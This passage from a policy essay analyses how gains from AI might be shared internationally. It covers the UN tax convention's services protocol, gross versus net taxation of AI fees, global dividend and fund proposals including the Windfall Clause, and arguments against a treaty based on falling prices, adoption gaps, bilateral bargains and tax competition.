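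The United Kingdom accepted a case for giving market countries more taxing rights over the largest and most profitable multinationals, but not over companies in general. This position is close to the bargain in Amount A, and it suggests that at least one rich country objects more to the breadth of Article 5 than to its principle.

The July draft of Article 21 leaves intact the thousands of tax treaties already in force but requires each party to take "progressive and meaningful steps" towards bringing them into line with the convention. If one party asks to renegotiate, the other must start talks in good faith and without undue delay, and both must report how many such requests they make or receive. They do not have to reach agreement. Brazil described this as a duty of best efforts, and the African Group wanted the treaty's governing conference to be able to set deadlines. Many European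 governments, Japan and Singapore thought that even the July version threatened legal certainty.

The UN released a revised framework draft on 16 November. The Center for Economic and Social Rights, a human-rights group, reviewed the draft in *The UN Tax Convention heads to Nairobi* and found that it met some states' demands but left several of the most important questions unresolved.

### How the services protocol would work

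Protocol I, on cross-border services, would change what a country can collect more directly than the framework would. Under the draft of 20 July 2026, a user country could tax payments to foreign companies for insurance, automated digital services, and any other service except transport. It could tax the gross payment, before the seller deducts any costs, up to a maximum rate. A business customer would typically withhold the tax from its payment and send it to its own government. The seller's home country would then have to credit the tax so that the seller does not pay twice.

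To apply this to AI, a tax office has to know where a service is used. An airline in one country might buy an AI system for its staff in a second, who use it to answer passengers in a third. For digital services, the tests in Article 6 are where the consumer lives, where the end users are and where the user data comes from. For other services, the tests in Article 5 of the protocol are who pays, where the work takes place, where the consumer lives and where the payer can deduct the fee. These tests can place the same service in different countries. ICTD found something like a ranking among them in the draft but doubted that it would prevent overlapping claims. Governments have not settled which test comes first, although IISD's *Midpoint of the UN Tax Convention Negotiations* (2026) reports broad support for the principle of avoiding overlapping claims to the same income.

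An earlier version of the protocol, dated 5 May, included online advertising, search, social media, gaming and cloud computing in its list of digital activities, according to The Next Web's *UN draft protocol would expand nations' right to tax tech giants*. Developing countries have since asked negotiators to name AI services too, the accounting firm PwC reports in *UN tax negotiations move from concepts to treaty text* (2026). The protocol would probably cover AI services even without naming them, because the July draft defines fees for services as "any payment in consideration for any service". A subscription to an AI model that did not count as automated would fall into this general category, but it would face different tests of location and perhaps a different maximum rate. Companies and tax offices could argue for years over which article applies. Naming AI would settle some of those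 arguments if negotiators can define it.

### A cap where the minimum tax has a floor

Protocol I sets a ceiling on source taxation, whereas the global minimum tax is a floor. If the agreed cap were 5%, a user country could charge less or nothing, but not more. The July draft leaves every rate blank. It is also unclear whether all the parties would agree on one cap or each pair of countries would negotiate its own. Separate negotiations would leave a small user country bargaining alone with a much larger host country.

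A 5% cap would let a country tax these fees at up to 5% where its treaties now prohibit any tax, but it would restrict a country with no treaties, which can charge 10% today. ICTD expects countries without treaties to hesitate for this reason. In return, the seller's home country would credit the tax, which most major exporting countries do not do for remote services without a treaty. The poorest countries, which have few treaties, would therefore be giving up some freedom to tax in the hope that less of the tax is passed on to their customers.

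Without a minimum tax, user countries might also undercut one another. The pressure to do so should be weaker than with ordinary profit taxes, since customers do not move abroad to save 5% on a subscription. A government might still waive the tax to keep AI cheap for local firms, or because it fears American retaliation against digital taxes.

The drafts contain some elements of a minimum tax. The protocol's subject-to-tax rule is meant to free the user country from the cap when the seller's home country taxes the income too lightly. In August the African Group asked for clearer terms, while Italy wanted to delete the rule. In February the African Group had proposed adding effective taxation "at a minimum rate" to the framework's article on harmful tax practices, with the rate to be set in a later protocol. The July version of that article sets no minimum rate. It commits governments to cooperate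 on common standards for identifying and deterring harmful practices, but only to explore measures for taxing the activities that benefit from them. A minimum rate is compatible with a right to tax at source, and the African Group has asked for both.

### What a 5% tax takes from an AI company

Suppose firms in a user country pay a foreign AI company 100 in fees. The country could either charge 5% of the gross fees or tax the company's net profit on them at an ordinary corporate rate of 25%. The revenue from the profit tax would depend on the company's margin.

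| | Margin 40% | Margin 10% | Margin −20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit on the fees | 40 | 10 | −20 |
| 5% tax on the gross fee | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gross tax as a share of profit | 12.5% | 50% | No profit to tax |
| 25% tax on all the profit | 10 | 2.50 | 0 |
| 25% tax on 30% of the profit (UN model formula) | 3 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 25% tax on a quarter of profit above 10% of revenue (Amount A formula) | 1.88 | 0 | 0 |

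The row that taxes all the profit is a benchmark, since nobody in the talks proposes giving the user country all of it. The next row uses Article 12B of the UN's model treaty, which lets a digital company pay tax on 30% of its estimated local profit instead of on its fees. The gross tax gives the user country more than either profit-sharing formula at every profit margin. It is also the only option that raises revenue from loss-making companies, which have included some leading AI developers.

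With a credit, the company may not bear the tax at all. If its home country taxes profit at 21%, it owes 8.40 at home on a profit of 40. The home country credits the 5 already paid abroad and collects the remaining 3.40. The company's total bill is still 8.40, but 5 of it now goes to the user country instead of the home country. With a margin of 10%, the home tax is only 2.10. The credit cannot exceed that, so the company pays 5 in total, 2.90 more than without the source tax. The loss-maker owes nothing at home, receives no credit and ends up with a loss of 25. In this example, the gross tax only moves revenue between governments if the company's margin is above about 24%. At lower margins, it adds to the cost of doing business.

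### Objections and replies

American companies have pressed the point about low margins most strongly. The National Foreign Trade Council's *Comments on the Co-Lead's Draft Protocol* (2026) argue that a gross tax "taxes revenue rather than income" whatever the rate, and that it hits companies hardest in their early, loss-making years. The African Group replied in August that withholding tax on gross fees is necessary in practice. To tax net profit, a tax office has to check the costs of a company whose accounts, engineers and data centres are all in another country, and many tax offices cannot do this.

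As a compromise, the draft lets the company choose net taxation. This answers the objection about loss-makers but gives up much of the revenue. The UN model formula taxes a fixed 30% of profit, so at a 25% corporate rate the net tax is 7.5% of profit, which is less than 5% of the fee unless the margin exceeds two-thirds. Almost every company would choose it, and a loss-making AI company would again pay nothing. The July draft replaces the fixed 30% with "a reasonable allocation" of profit, which governments on both sides disliked. IISD reports that Switzerland and France called the rule unpredictable and unworkable, and Kenya thought it prone to abuse.

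ICTD identified two ways to abuse it. A company could place a few employees in the user country and argue that only the income those employees generate is taxable there. Or an AI group could sell through a subsidiary that pays most of its revenue to a sister company as licence fees, leaving little profit to allocate. The second method brings back the profit shifting that source taxation was meant to avoid. Article 12B prevents this by using the whole group's margin. The Tax Justice Network's *Submission to Workstream II on Taxation of Income from Cross-Border Services* (2026) goes further and calls for more work on dividing net profit among countries by formula.

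Double taxation is a more serious problem than the simple credit suggests. The National Foreign Trade Council lists several ways in which credits fail, including mismatched timing, missing documents and disputes over whether the tax was valid. The protocol also covers digital services taxes, but the United States credits only foreign taxes that it regards as income taxes, so a US company could pay 5 abroad and the full 8.40 at home. Some of these problems have technical remedies. ICTD suggests letting companies carry unused credits into later years and pool credits from different kinds of income, as many countries already do in their own law. A carry-forward would help an AI company that loses money now and becomes profitable later, but not one whose home country stays outside the protocol and refuses the credit.

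The seller may also pass the tax on to its customers. To keep 100 after a 5% tax, it has to charge 105.26, and some contracts include a clause that raises the price automatically. Local firms would then be paying their own government's tax through higher prices. The Council cites a study that the International Chamber of Commerce commissioned from Oxford Economics on a similar article in the UN model. Oxford Economics predicted that losses from reduced trade, investment and growth would offset all the revenue developing countries gained from the tax. José Antonio Ocampo, a former finance minister of Colombia, called the analysis flawed, and the head of the Tax Justice Network called the report "a shameless attempt to muddy the debates".

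A company that expects a full credit has little reason to raise its price, because the source tax costs it nothing overall. Companies with thin margins or no credit have a stronger reason, and they can raise prices more easily where customers have few rival systems. The effect will therefore probably vary between AI companies and between countries, so a single global estimate is of limited use. The Council asks for country-by-country estimates before negotiators fix the rates.

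Collecting the tax from individuals is even harder. A bank can withhold 5% from an invoice, but a student who pays $20 a month by card will not. The Council wants to exempt small transactions, which would spare companies a good deal of paperwork but might also exempt most consumer spending on AI. Another method would build on value-added tax. CFS's *Key Issues in UNFCITC Protocol I* (2025), a briefing from the University of Nairobi, notes that countries already have place-of-supply rules and registration thresholds for applying value-added tax to cross-border services. Governments could plausibly require a large AI company to use the same registration to report its fees.

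### How much opting out the rule can survive

The protocol would be useful to countries with many treaties only if it overrides those treaties, and the provision on this is still blank in the July draft. Many European governments want each country to choose which of its treaties the protocol changes. Their precedent is a 2017 OECD convention against tax avoidance, known as the MLI, which changes only the treaties its signatories list. The African Group and India want the core rules to apply to every party once it joins.

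A floor can let governments choose their own methods because the other parties care only about the result. Letting governments opt out treaty by treaty is different, because it allows one party to decide whether another gets anything. For example, a host country that has treaties with 40 user countries could list only the five that buy little from it. It would still comply with the protocol, but the other 35 would be no better off. ICTD warns that with this much choice, the protocol might work like another model treaty, which countries can copy or ignore.

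There is also a reasonable case for opt-outs. A country may have accepted low taxes on service fees in a tax treaty in return for something else, so overriding that part reopens the bargain. China has defended flexibility on these grounds. Opt-outs might also attract countries that would otherwise refuse to sign. ICTD judges that countries exporting more services than they import have the weakest direct incentive to join, though they would gain lower gross rates and more certainty in some markets. If only countries that mainly import AI joined a strict protocol, it would shift very little revenue, because they sell one another little AI.

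The convention could also let countries opt out at several levels. Governments broadly agree that no country should have to join a protocol. Some also want to allow reservations to the framework itself, which Article 25 of the July draft prohibits. Tanzania warned in August that optional protocols with optional provisions under an optional framework would produce "optional international tax cooperation".

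Between these positions, Switzerland has suggested combining mandatory and optional provisions, and Ghana would allow choice over rate thresholds and administrative details but not over which country may tax. The MLI is a better precedent for this than its European supporters imply, because it also has a mandatory core. Every signatory must meet its minimum standard against treaty abuse but can choose among methods of doing so. Protocol I could likewise override all treaties between its parties but let each user country choose its rate below the cap and its method of collection.

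Negotiators can adopt such a text by majority if they fail to reach consensus, as the official leading the protocol talks reminded them in August. Some European delegates skipped part of an afternoon session in protest. A protocol adopted by majority would still bind only the countries that ratify it, and the United States, the largest host country, left the talks in 2025.

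## The case for a global fund or dividend

A tax on AI services raises the most money in the countries that buy the most AI. Suppose a poor country of 20 million people imports $50 million of AI services a year. A 5% tax would raise $2.5 million a year, or 12.5 cents per person. A minimum tax on profits may raise nothing there. Supporters of a global fund conclude that tax rules only determine which government collects the money, and that a common pool, distributed by need or equally per person, is required to reach everyone.

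In *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova, a founding researcher at the Windfall Trust, proposes a global dividend, meaning regular payments to individuals everywhere from a fund that holds part of the wealth AI creates. Her proposal addresses a scenario, which she does not present as a forecast, in which AI does a growing share of paid work, wages stop rising with productivity, and companies bring production home from poor countries because machines cost less than even the lowest-paid workers. She cites a PwC estimate that AI could add $15.7 trillion to world output by 2030, with only $1.7 trillion of it in the Global South outside China.

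In her view, AI companies build on public data, shared infrastructure and accumulated human knowledge, so the payments would not be charity. She suggests giving AI companies their exemptions from copyright law in exchange for an income for everyone else.

### Who would receive it, and how much

Two American funds serve as models. Alaska pays every resident a yearly dividend from oil revenue, typically $1,000 to $2,000, but residents own no part of the fund and the state can cut the payment in a budget crisis. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians pays its members $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from casino revenue. Tribal law protects these payments, and children's shares stay in trust until they grow up. Yelizarova wants people to have a claim like the Cherokee members', which a government short of money cannot suspend.

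Yelizarova names no amount for a worldwide payment. Paying $1,000 a year to eight billion people would cost $8 trillion. The Windfall Trust hopes to raise $400 billion a year from a 25% minimum tax, which would come to $50 per person. Yelizarova would therefore pay the poorest communities first and widen coverage as the fund grows. According to Dennis and colleagues, nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty. Dividing the $400 billion among them would give each about $570 a year. Yelizarova also expects AI to make goods cheaper, so small payments would buy more, though this helps less with land or housing.

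The fund should probably keep its assets and pay out only the income. After the Soviet Union fell, Russia gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, and many people who needed cash sold them cheaply to brokers. Czechoslovakia's vouchers worked better, which Yelizarova attributes to public education campaigns and a steadier economy.

### Where the money could come from

Dennis and colleagues like that a fund holding shares in AI companies would act as insurance, gaining value when AI disrupts the most jobs. But whoever sets up the fund would have to acquire the shares before they become expensive, and guess whether the profits will go to model developers, chipmakers, cloud providers or the firms that use AI to replace staff.

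Yelizarova also considers directly charging companies that replace workers with AI. AI providers would sell their best systems only to companies that pay into the fund when they automate much of their workforce. She admits this is fragile because a provider that waived the condition could take its rivals' customers.

Dennis and colleagues think a joint fund financed by governments and companies might have more legitimacy than separate aid programmes and would spare each donor from designing its own. The fund they describe would make grants, for infrastructure, for instance, so it would not necessarily pay anyone a dividend.

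### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies sign binding contracts to give away part of any enormous profits they earn. They would sign before any of them has a clear prospect of such profits, when the promise costs little because they will probably never have to pay. The payment depends on a company's pre-tax profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The paper's illustrative schedule works like income tax brackets.

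| Profit as a share of gross world product | Share of the profit in this bracket that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion. It owes 1% on the next $2.412 trillion, or $24.12 billion, and 20% on the remaining $2.32 trillion, or $464 billion. The total is $488.12 billion, a little under 10% of its profit. Shared among ten billion people, that would be about $49 each.

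At more ordinary profits, the clause raises very little. If world output is $120 trillion, a company with a profit of $200 billion owes $800 million, or 0.4% of its profit, and the 20% rate applies only to profits above $1.2 trillion. The amount raised also depends heavily on profits being concentrated in one company. A single company that earned 9% of world output would owe about 1.6% of world output, whereas ten companies that earned 0.9% each would together owe 0.08%.

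To estimate what signing would cost, O'Keefe and colleagues assumed that the company in the 2060 example had a 1% chance of reaching such profits and would then pay $488 billion every year forever. They discounted future payments by 10% a year. The expected cost in 2019 was $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor in America gave in 2015. (The more usual way of discounting at 10% gives about $1.1 billion, which doesn't change the point much.) At a 10% chance, the cost would be ten times as high. They called the project time-sensitive because a company becomes less willing to sign as the windfall becomes more likely.

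Even a small expected cost may matter to investors. If two AI companies are otherwise alike, an investor should prefer the one that has not signed, because it will keep all of its profit. The signatory then has to pay more for capital and may lose to a less public-spirited rival. O'Keefe and colleagues take this problem seriously and suggest that the company could meet its obligation in shares instead of cash, then raise new money by issuing preferred shares with a superior claim to the windfall.

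This reply seems weak, because it protects new investors only to the extent that it takes money from the fund. If a company signs when it has 100 shares and later issues 900 that are free of the clause, the obligation applies to only a tenth of its profits. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that the clause may not be worth pursuing if it unavoidably distorts incentives. Yelizarova adds that companies can shift or reinvest profits to stay below the threshold. The 2020 proposal counts every subsidiary's profit, which deals with shifting but not with reinvestment.

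A treaty deals with the investor objection better than a voluntary contract does, because competing companies would face the same charge if all the host countries joined. O'Keefe and colleagues preferred a contract partly because they thought a global tax was politically infeasible and expected national taxes to benefit mostly the taxing country's own citizens. They would let a well-designed and legitimate global tax replace the contract.

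### What AI companies have offered since

OpenAI once had a similar arrangement, which capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised the excess to its non-profit parent. Dennis and colleagues reported that by early 2025 OpenAI was planning to drop the cap to attract investors, and that no other company in the AI supply chain had a structure that required it to distribute profits above a threshold.

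In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and in firms that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. The proposal left open how to finance the fund. Chief executive Sam Altman had suggested elsewhere a 2.5% levy on companies above a certain valuation, according to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*. OpenAI described its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

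By July, Altman was reportedly floating a plan for leading AI companies to give 5% of their equity to a US sovereign fund (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). Senator Bernie Sanders wants a 50% stake. *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026), which is critical of both ideas, values that stake at $7 trillion. At the same valuations, 5% would be worth $700 billion. An annual payout of 4% would come to about $80 per American, or $3.50 per person if it were shared worldwide.

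Anthropic (2026) published a framework in June with measures for three levels of American unemployment. Even with unemployment around 5%, the framework would give every American an investment account, which the government could fund partly with equity in AI companies. If unemployment passed its historical peaks, the government might raise new revenue from levies on AI use, measured by computing power, revenue or tokens (the units of text that models process). Anthropic does not yet advocate these levies, but writes that it is "ready and willing to pay our fair share." It intends its principles to be global and urges other countries to improve their own safety nets, but the framework includes no payments to them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for taxes on "relevant companies" to fund a basic income if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, according to Bloomberg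 Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026).

Private donors may well send some of the gains from AI abroad. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, or roughly $21 billion based on Fortune's (2026) January estimate of about $3.7 billion each. NDTV reports that employees have separately pledged shares worth billions. Amodei has praised the Gates Foundation and PEPFAR, the American programme against HIV, for saving lives in the developing world. But donors choose where their gifts go, so Malawi's finance ministry, for example, cannot include any of this money in a budget.

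In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman suspects that AI companies want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to become profitable. If he is right, that would explain their interest in an American fund, because the US government can offer this insurance and most user countries cannot.

### A contribution floor

The version of pooling closest to a minimum standard puts the duty on governments. Under a contribution floor, each country pays at least a set share of a measured AI gain into the fund and decides for itself how to raise the money. One possible clause, with an illustrative rate of 5%, is:

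> Every year, each party pays the fund cash equal to at least 5% of the worldwide AI profits of the large companies headquartered in its territory. It may raise the money however it chooses. The payment counts only if the party's other foreign aid, as a share of national income, stays at or above its average for the three years before negotiations began. The fund's auditors may inspect the accounts used to calculate the payment. If a party pays too little, the other parties may collect the missing amount from its AI companies' sales in their territory and pass it to the fund.

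The clause counts worldwide profits so that a company cannot lower the payment by moving profits to a subsidiary in a tax haven. A country owes nothing if it has no large AI company or if its AI companies are all losing money. The second case is a weakness that the clause shares with a tax floor.

Host Country A might add a five-point surcharge to its tax on AI profits, while host Country B keeps its taxes unchanged and pays from its general budget.

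| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| AI profits of its companies | $200 billion | $20 billion |
| Minimum payment | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| Other foreign aid before the treaty | $30 billion | $3 billion |
| Aid plus payment, if honest | $40 billion | $4 billion |
| Aid plus payment, after cheating | $34 billion | $3 billion |

Both methods comply, although in B the cost falls on all taxpayers, including workers displaced by AI. A could return $6 billion of the surcharge to its companies as research credits. Such credits would undermine a tax floor, but the fund would still get its $10 billion, and A's other taxpayers would cover the difference.

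A's best way to cheat is to understate the base used to calculate its payment. Its companies sell AI bundled with cloud storage, search and office software, so its tax office could accept that $120 billion of the $200 billion is unrelated to AI, which would cut the payment to $4 billion. The surcharge makes this more tempting because a lower figure saves money for both the companies and the government. In B, only the government would save money.

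B is more likely to cheat with its aid budget. It could close a $1 billion vaccine programme and send the same money to the fund, leaving poor countries with $3 billion in total, as before. The clause forbids this by requiring B to maintain its other aid. B might then relabel domestic spending, such as the cost of housing refugees, as aid, so the treaty would also need a fixed definition of aid. The baseline comes from the years before negotiations because a government that saw the treaty coming could otherwise cut its aid first. The clause requires cash because B could otherwise buy AI subscriptions from its own companies at a large discount and count them at full price.

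The last sentence of the clause borrows from the backstop rule in the global minimum tax. If A pays $4 billion, other parties can pursue the missing $6 billion through the local sales of A's companies. Proving the shortfall requires A's accounts and may be harder than collecting the money.

### Objections to pooling

A contribution floor asks governments to give up less control than a global tax would, because they keep their own tax systems, but it still commits future parliaments to sending money abroad. Recipient countries also have a complaint about sovereignty, because a fund that pays citizens directly lets foreigners decide how to distribute a possibly large sum inside the country. If the fund pays the government instead, Dennis and colleagues expect concerns about transparency and political interference. One compromise is to let each recipient country choose between direct payments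 and an audited programme of its own, though the least transparent governments would presumably choose the programme.

Disputes over who governs the fund could be worse, because small differences in the rules can redirect a lot of money. Countries A and B together owe $11 billion. An equal split among 190 countries would give Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, some $5,800 per person and India about 4 cents, while a split by population would give everyone about $1.40. Host countries will want votes in proportion to what they pay, and recipients will want votes in proportion to population or one for each country. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest electing some of the decision-makers, giving international organisations a role, or letting individuals challenge the fund in court. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* warns, about AI governance generally, that poorer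 countries are unlikely to cooperate with a system that rich ones design and present to them. A dividend would give the board much less to fight over than grants would, provided the treaty itself fixes who gets paid and by what formula.

Donor fatigue is a hard objection to answer, given how few governments meet the existing target for foreign aid. Voters who are losing their own jobs to AI may resent paying strangers abroad. Yelizarova hopes that governments will come to see redistribution as a way to keep up demand when wages fall. This is a good reason to pay people at home, but a weaker one to pay people abroad, who will spend much of the money outside the donor country. A better answer is to transfer company shares to the fund once, so that it does not depend on an annual vote. The fund would then bear the risk that the shares lose value and have a financial interest in the companies'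 success.

The usual way to keep corrupt officials from taking the money is to send it straight to people's phones or bank accounts. For the fund's own staff, O'Keefe and colleagues list ordinary safeguards, such as requiring two people to approve each payment, rewarding whistleblowers and using outside reviewers. None of this helps if the fund can't identify the recipients. Anthropic cites an International Labour Organization figure that only 52% of the world's people have any social protection. In many of the poorest places, a fund would have to pay for reliable registers and payment systems before it could pay a dividend.

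## The case against a treaty on AI gains

The proposals for a tax floor, source taxation and a global fund all try to move money that AI companies or their home governments would otherwise keep. Some opponents argue that this money is the smaller part of the gains, and that low prices will deliver most of the value to users without a treaty. Others accept that poorer countries need help but think host countries will give it more willingly through separate bargains. Defenders of tax competition object to the tax floor because they believe low taxes attract investment and restrain governments. These views are somewhat in tension, and someone could hold one while rejecting the others.

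### Falling prices

William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators kept about 2.2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Competition passed most of the rest to customers. If AI follows the same pattern, a product that creates $100 of value would leave its developer $2.20 of extra profit, and a 25% tax on that profit would raise 55 cents. Users would receive the other $97.80 without a treaty, and governments might spend ten years negotiating one to share the 55 cents.

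AI prices have so far behaved much as this argument predicts. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the cost of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming fell by a factor of five to ten each year between April 2024 and November 2025. At that pace, a task that costs $100 today would cost $10 to $20 in a year and $1 to $4 in two years.

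Competition is part of the reason. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of its small model GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, to $0.20 per million input tokens, about five weeks after announcing it. Woolf (2026) points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* that OpenAI's own chart suggests a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek would otherwise have been better value. Open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, make this pressure hard to avoid. On OpenRouter, a platform where developers buy access to many companies' models, the open-weight share of tokens rose from 31% to 78% in a year, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026*.

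The average price per token on OpenRouter fell by 84% between January and November. The price of a like-for-like purchase probably fell by less, because some of the drop reflects a change in what people buy. AI agents reread the same text many times, and sellers charge much less for text they have already stored. Ramp, a company that manages corporate spending, provides better evidence that customers are gaining. Its lead economist reports in *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) that businesses used more tokens for two months in a row without spending more on them.

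Sellers have still done well over the year. Spending on OpenRouter grew 8.4-fold, and closed models received nearly three-quarters of it while processing less than a quarter of the tokens. Customers therefore paid roughly ten times as much per token for closed models as for open ones. These figures measure revenue rather than profit, but a premium that large suggests the leaders still have pricing power. The best models are also becoming more expensive to use, because they are larger and reason for longer. Gundlach and colleagues put the increase at between threefold and eighteenfold a year.

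How much this matters depends on the user. A rural clinic may be happy with last year's model at a tenth of the price. A software exporter in Vietnam whose American rivals use the newest model is in a worse position, because its customers will compare its products with theirs.

If competition does eliminate AI profits, a tax on those profits will raise little money and do little harm. The market argument is therefore a weak reason to oppose a profit-tax floor, which would apply only if profits persisted. It is a better reason to oppose a 5% tax on gross fees, which could make AI more expensive even when its sellers make no profit.

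### Who uses AI so far

Low prices help only people who use the product. The steam engine took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*. By contrast, middle-income countries generated half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. That is fast, although those countries also have about three-quarters of the world's people.

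The figures below are Microsoft's estimates of the share of working-age people who use generative AI in the Global North and the Global South, roughly the richer and poorer countries. They come from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) and *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The second-quarter figures come from a Chinese news report on Microsoft's data, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

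| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap in percentage points has widened in each period, and it was only 9.8 points in the first half of 2025. But the ratio has hardly changed since late 2025, because use has grown at almost the same proportional rate in both regions. When two groups start from different levels and grow at the same rate, the gap in points widens. The market argument gives reason to hope that poorer countries will catch up, and these figures don't show that happening. But they are weaker evidence of a growing divide than the gap in points suggests.

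Counting users also leaves out how much each person uses AI. Relative to the working-age population, people in high-income countries use Anthropic's Claude about four times as much as people in middle-income countries, according to the World Bank's *From predictions to practice*. India has the second-highest total use of Claude, but Anthropic ranks it 101st of 116 countries per person. The 20 countries with the heaviest use per person recently increased their share of population-adjusted use from 45% to 48%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. These figures cover only Claude, though, so they leave out, for example, a student in Nairobi who uses a free Chinese model.

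Anthropic has estimated that a country with 1% more income per person uses Claude 0.7% more. On that basis, a country with a tenth of another's income per person would use it about a fifth as much. But in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, Strauss (2026) reanalysed the data and found that income did not explain differences in use among middle-income countries, where much of the world's population lives. If Strauss is right, cheaper subscriptions alone will not close the gap in use there. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists other obstacles, including unreliable electricity, poor internet connections, and a lack of skills and local data.

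### Bargains instead of common rules

Because of those obstacles, some people would rather share access and skills than money. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that technology often has advantages over aid money, which tends to come with conditions and distortions. They cite mobile phones, which helped people in low-income countries earn a living, learn and get medical care. For AI, they expect a mixture of routes, including openly released models, free services and coordinated global action, so their argument favours technology without ruling out a treaty.

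The World Bank recommends "small AI", its term for cheap tools that do specific tasks and can work through text messages or voice calls on a basic phone. It also warns that importing tools is not enough, because countries have to adapt them to local languages and institutions. One country may need a speech model for its main language, while its neighbour needs a power line. A uniform treaty obligation would be poorly suited to such different needs, whereas two governments can negotiate over exactly what one of them lacks.

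Bargains also give the host country a reason to keep its promises. In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, Justen proposes that the United States offer other countries money, monitored access to advanced models, or security guarantees in exchange for something it wants. For example, allies could get access to models not sold to the public and in return stop AI weapons from spreading from their territory. The precedent is the Marshall Plan, under which American aid rebuilt Western Europe and gave the United States stronger allies and new markets. Under a contribution floor, by contrast, a host country pays the same whether or not the recipients do anything for it.

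American policy shows that a host country will spread access to AI without a treaty when doing so suits it. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, directing the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to offer foreign buyers complete packages of chips, models, security and applications. The government can back selected packages with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. But this is a programme for selling AI, and the buyers' money goes to American companies.

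The main weakness of bargaining is that many countries have little to bargain with. The Netherlands has ASML's chip-making machines and Taiwan has its chip factories. India has an enormous market, so Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest it might win better terms for other developing countries as well as itself. Malawi has none of these. It might still benefit from rivalry between the United States and China, but Wiaterek and Snoeij expect that rivalry to concentrate power in the two leading countries, partly because fewer middle powers can supply AI than can supply ordinary foreign aid. Poorer countries could bargain as a group, but that would mean drafting common rules of their own.

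Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) take the case for access seriously but still want to share money. Their *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, published by Oxford's AI governance initiative, combines redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and limiting the spread of dangerous capabilities. They think AI governance lacks systematic ways to do this, so their work gives little support to leaving sharing to whatever deals the host countries choose to make.

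### Security and coercion

Sharing access can also spread the ability to do harm. A model that helps a laboratory design vaccines may help someone else design a pathogen, and a treaty that guarantees access to every party would give that access to governments the host country doesn't trust. Justen points to Atoms for Peace, the American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology from the 1950s and may have contributed to the spread of nuclear weapons.

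Justen suggests several ways to limit the danger. The host country could share narrow models built for one purpose, such as medical diagnosis, or general models one to three generations behind its best. It could keep the model on its own computers, watch how people use it, filter the answers, slow it down, and cut off anyone who misuses it. These precautions would let a host share much more than it could by handing over the model itself.

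Nobody can monitor or revoke access to an open-weight model once thousands of people have copied the file. Market optimists rely on these models to keep AI cheap, so they disagree with people who want access to be monitored and revocable. A security rule strict enough to stop open releases would remove much of the competition that has been driving prices down.

The provider's control over an AI system makes access safer, but it also makes the recipient vulnerable. Suppose a country moves its hospital records, tax collection and schools onto an American AI system. In a later dispute over fishing rights, the United States might get its way without military force by threatening to end the service. Even if it never makes that threat, the recipient has to consider the possibility whenever the two governments disagree.

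The risk that the host country will later cut off access affects whether a bargain is possible at all. If a country's own AI programme is worth $10 billion a year to it, and the United States offers access worth $15 billion in exchange for closing the programme, the country should accept only if it thinks the chance of losing access is below one in three. This assumes that it could not restart its programme. To reduce the risk, Justen suggests moving in small reversible steps, or placing money in escrow that the host would forfeit by breaking its word. Justen also doubts that ordinary benefits would persuade a rival such as China to stop, and thinks the United States might have to share real power, such as a veto over how it develops or uses its most advanced models. Countries might also speed up dangerous AI programmes in order to be paid for stopping them.

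Justen proposes a formal treaty as one remedy. A minimum standard might work well here, such as a rule that no host country may withdraw civilian AI services without a year's notice unless an independent panel finds serious misuse. Countries could still negotiate better terms individually. Recipients could also protect themselves by following the World Bank's advice to use systems that work with several suppliers, and by keeping an open-weight model as a backup.

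### The defence of tax competition

Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan thought tax competition protects citizens, whereas supporters of a floor think it traps governments in a race to the bottom. In *The Power to Tax* (1980), they modelled a government that collects as much revenue as it can because elections control it only weakly. If people and capital can leave, even such a government has to offer decent value for its taxes. They likened an agreement among governments to stop competing on tax to an agreement among companies to stop competing on price.

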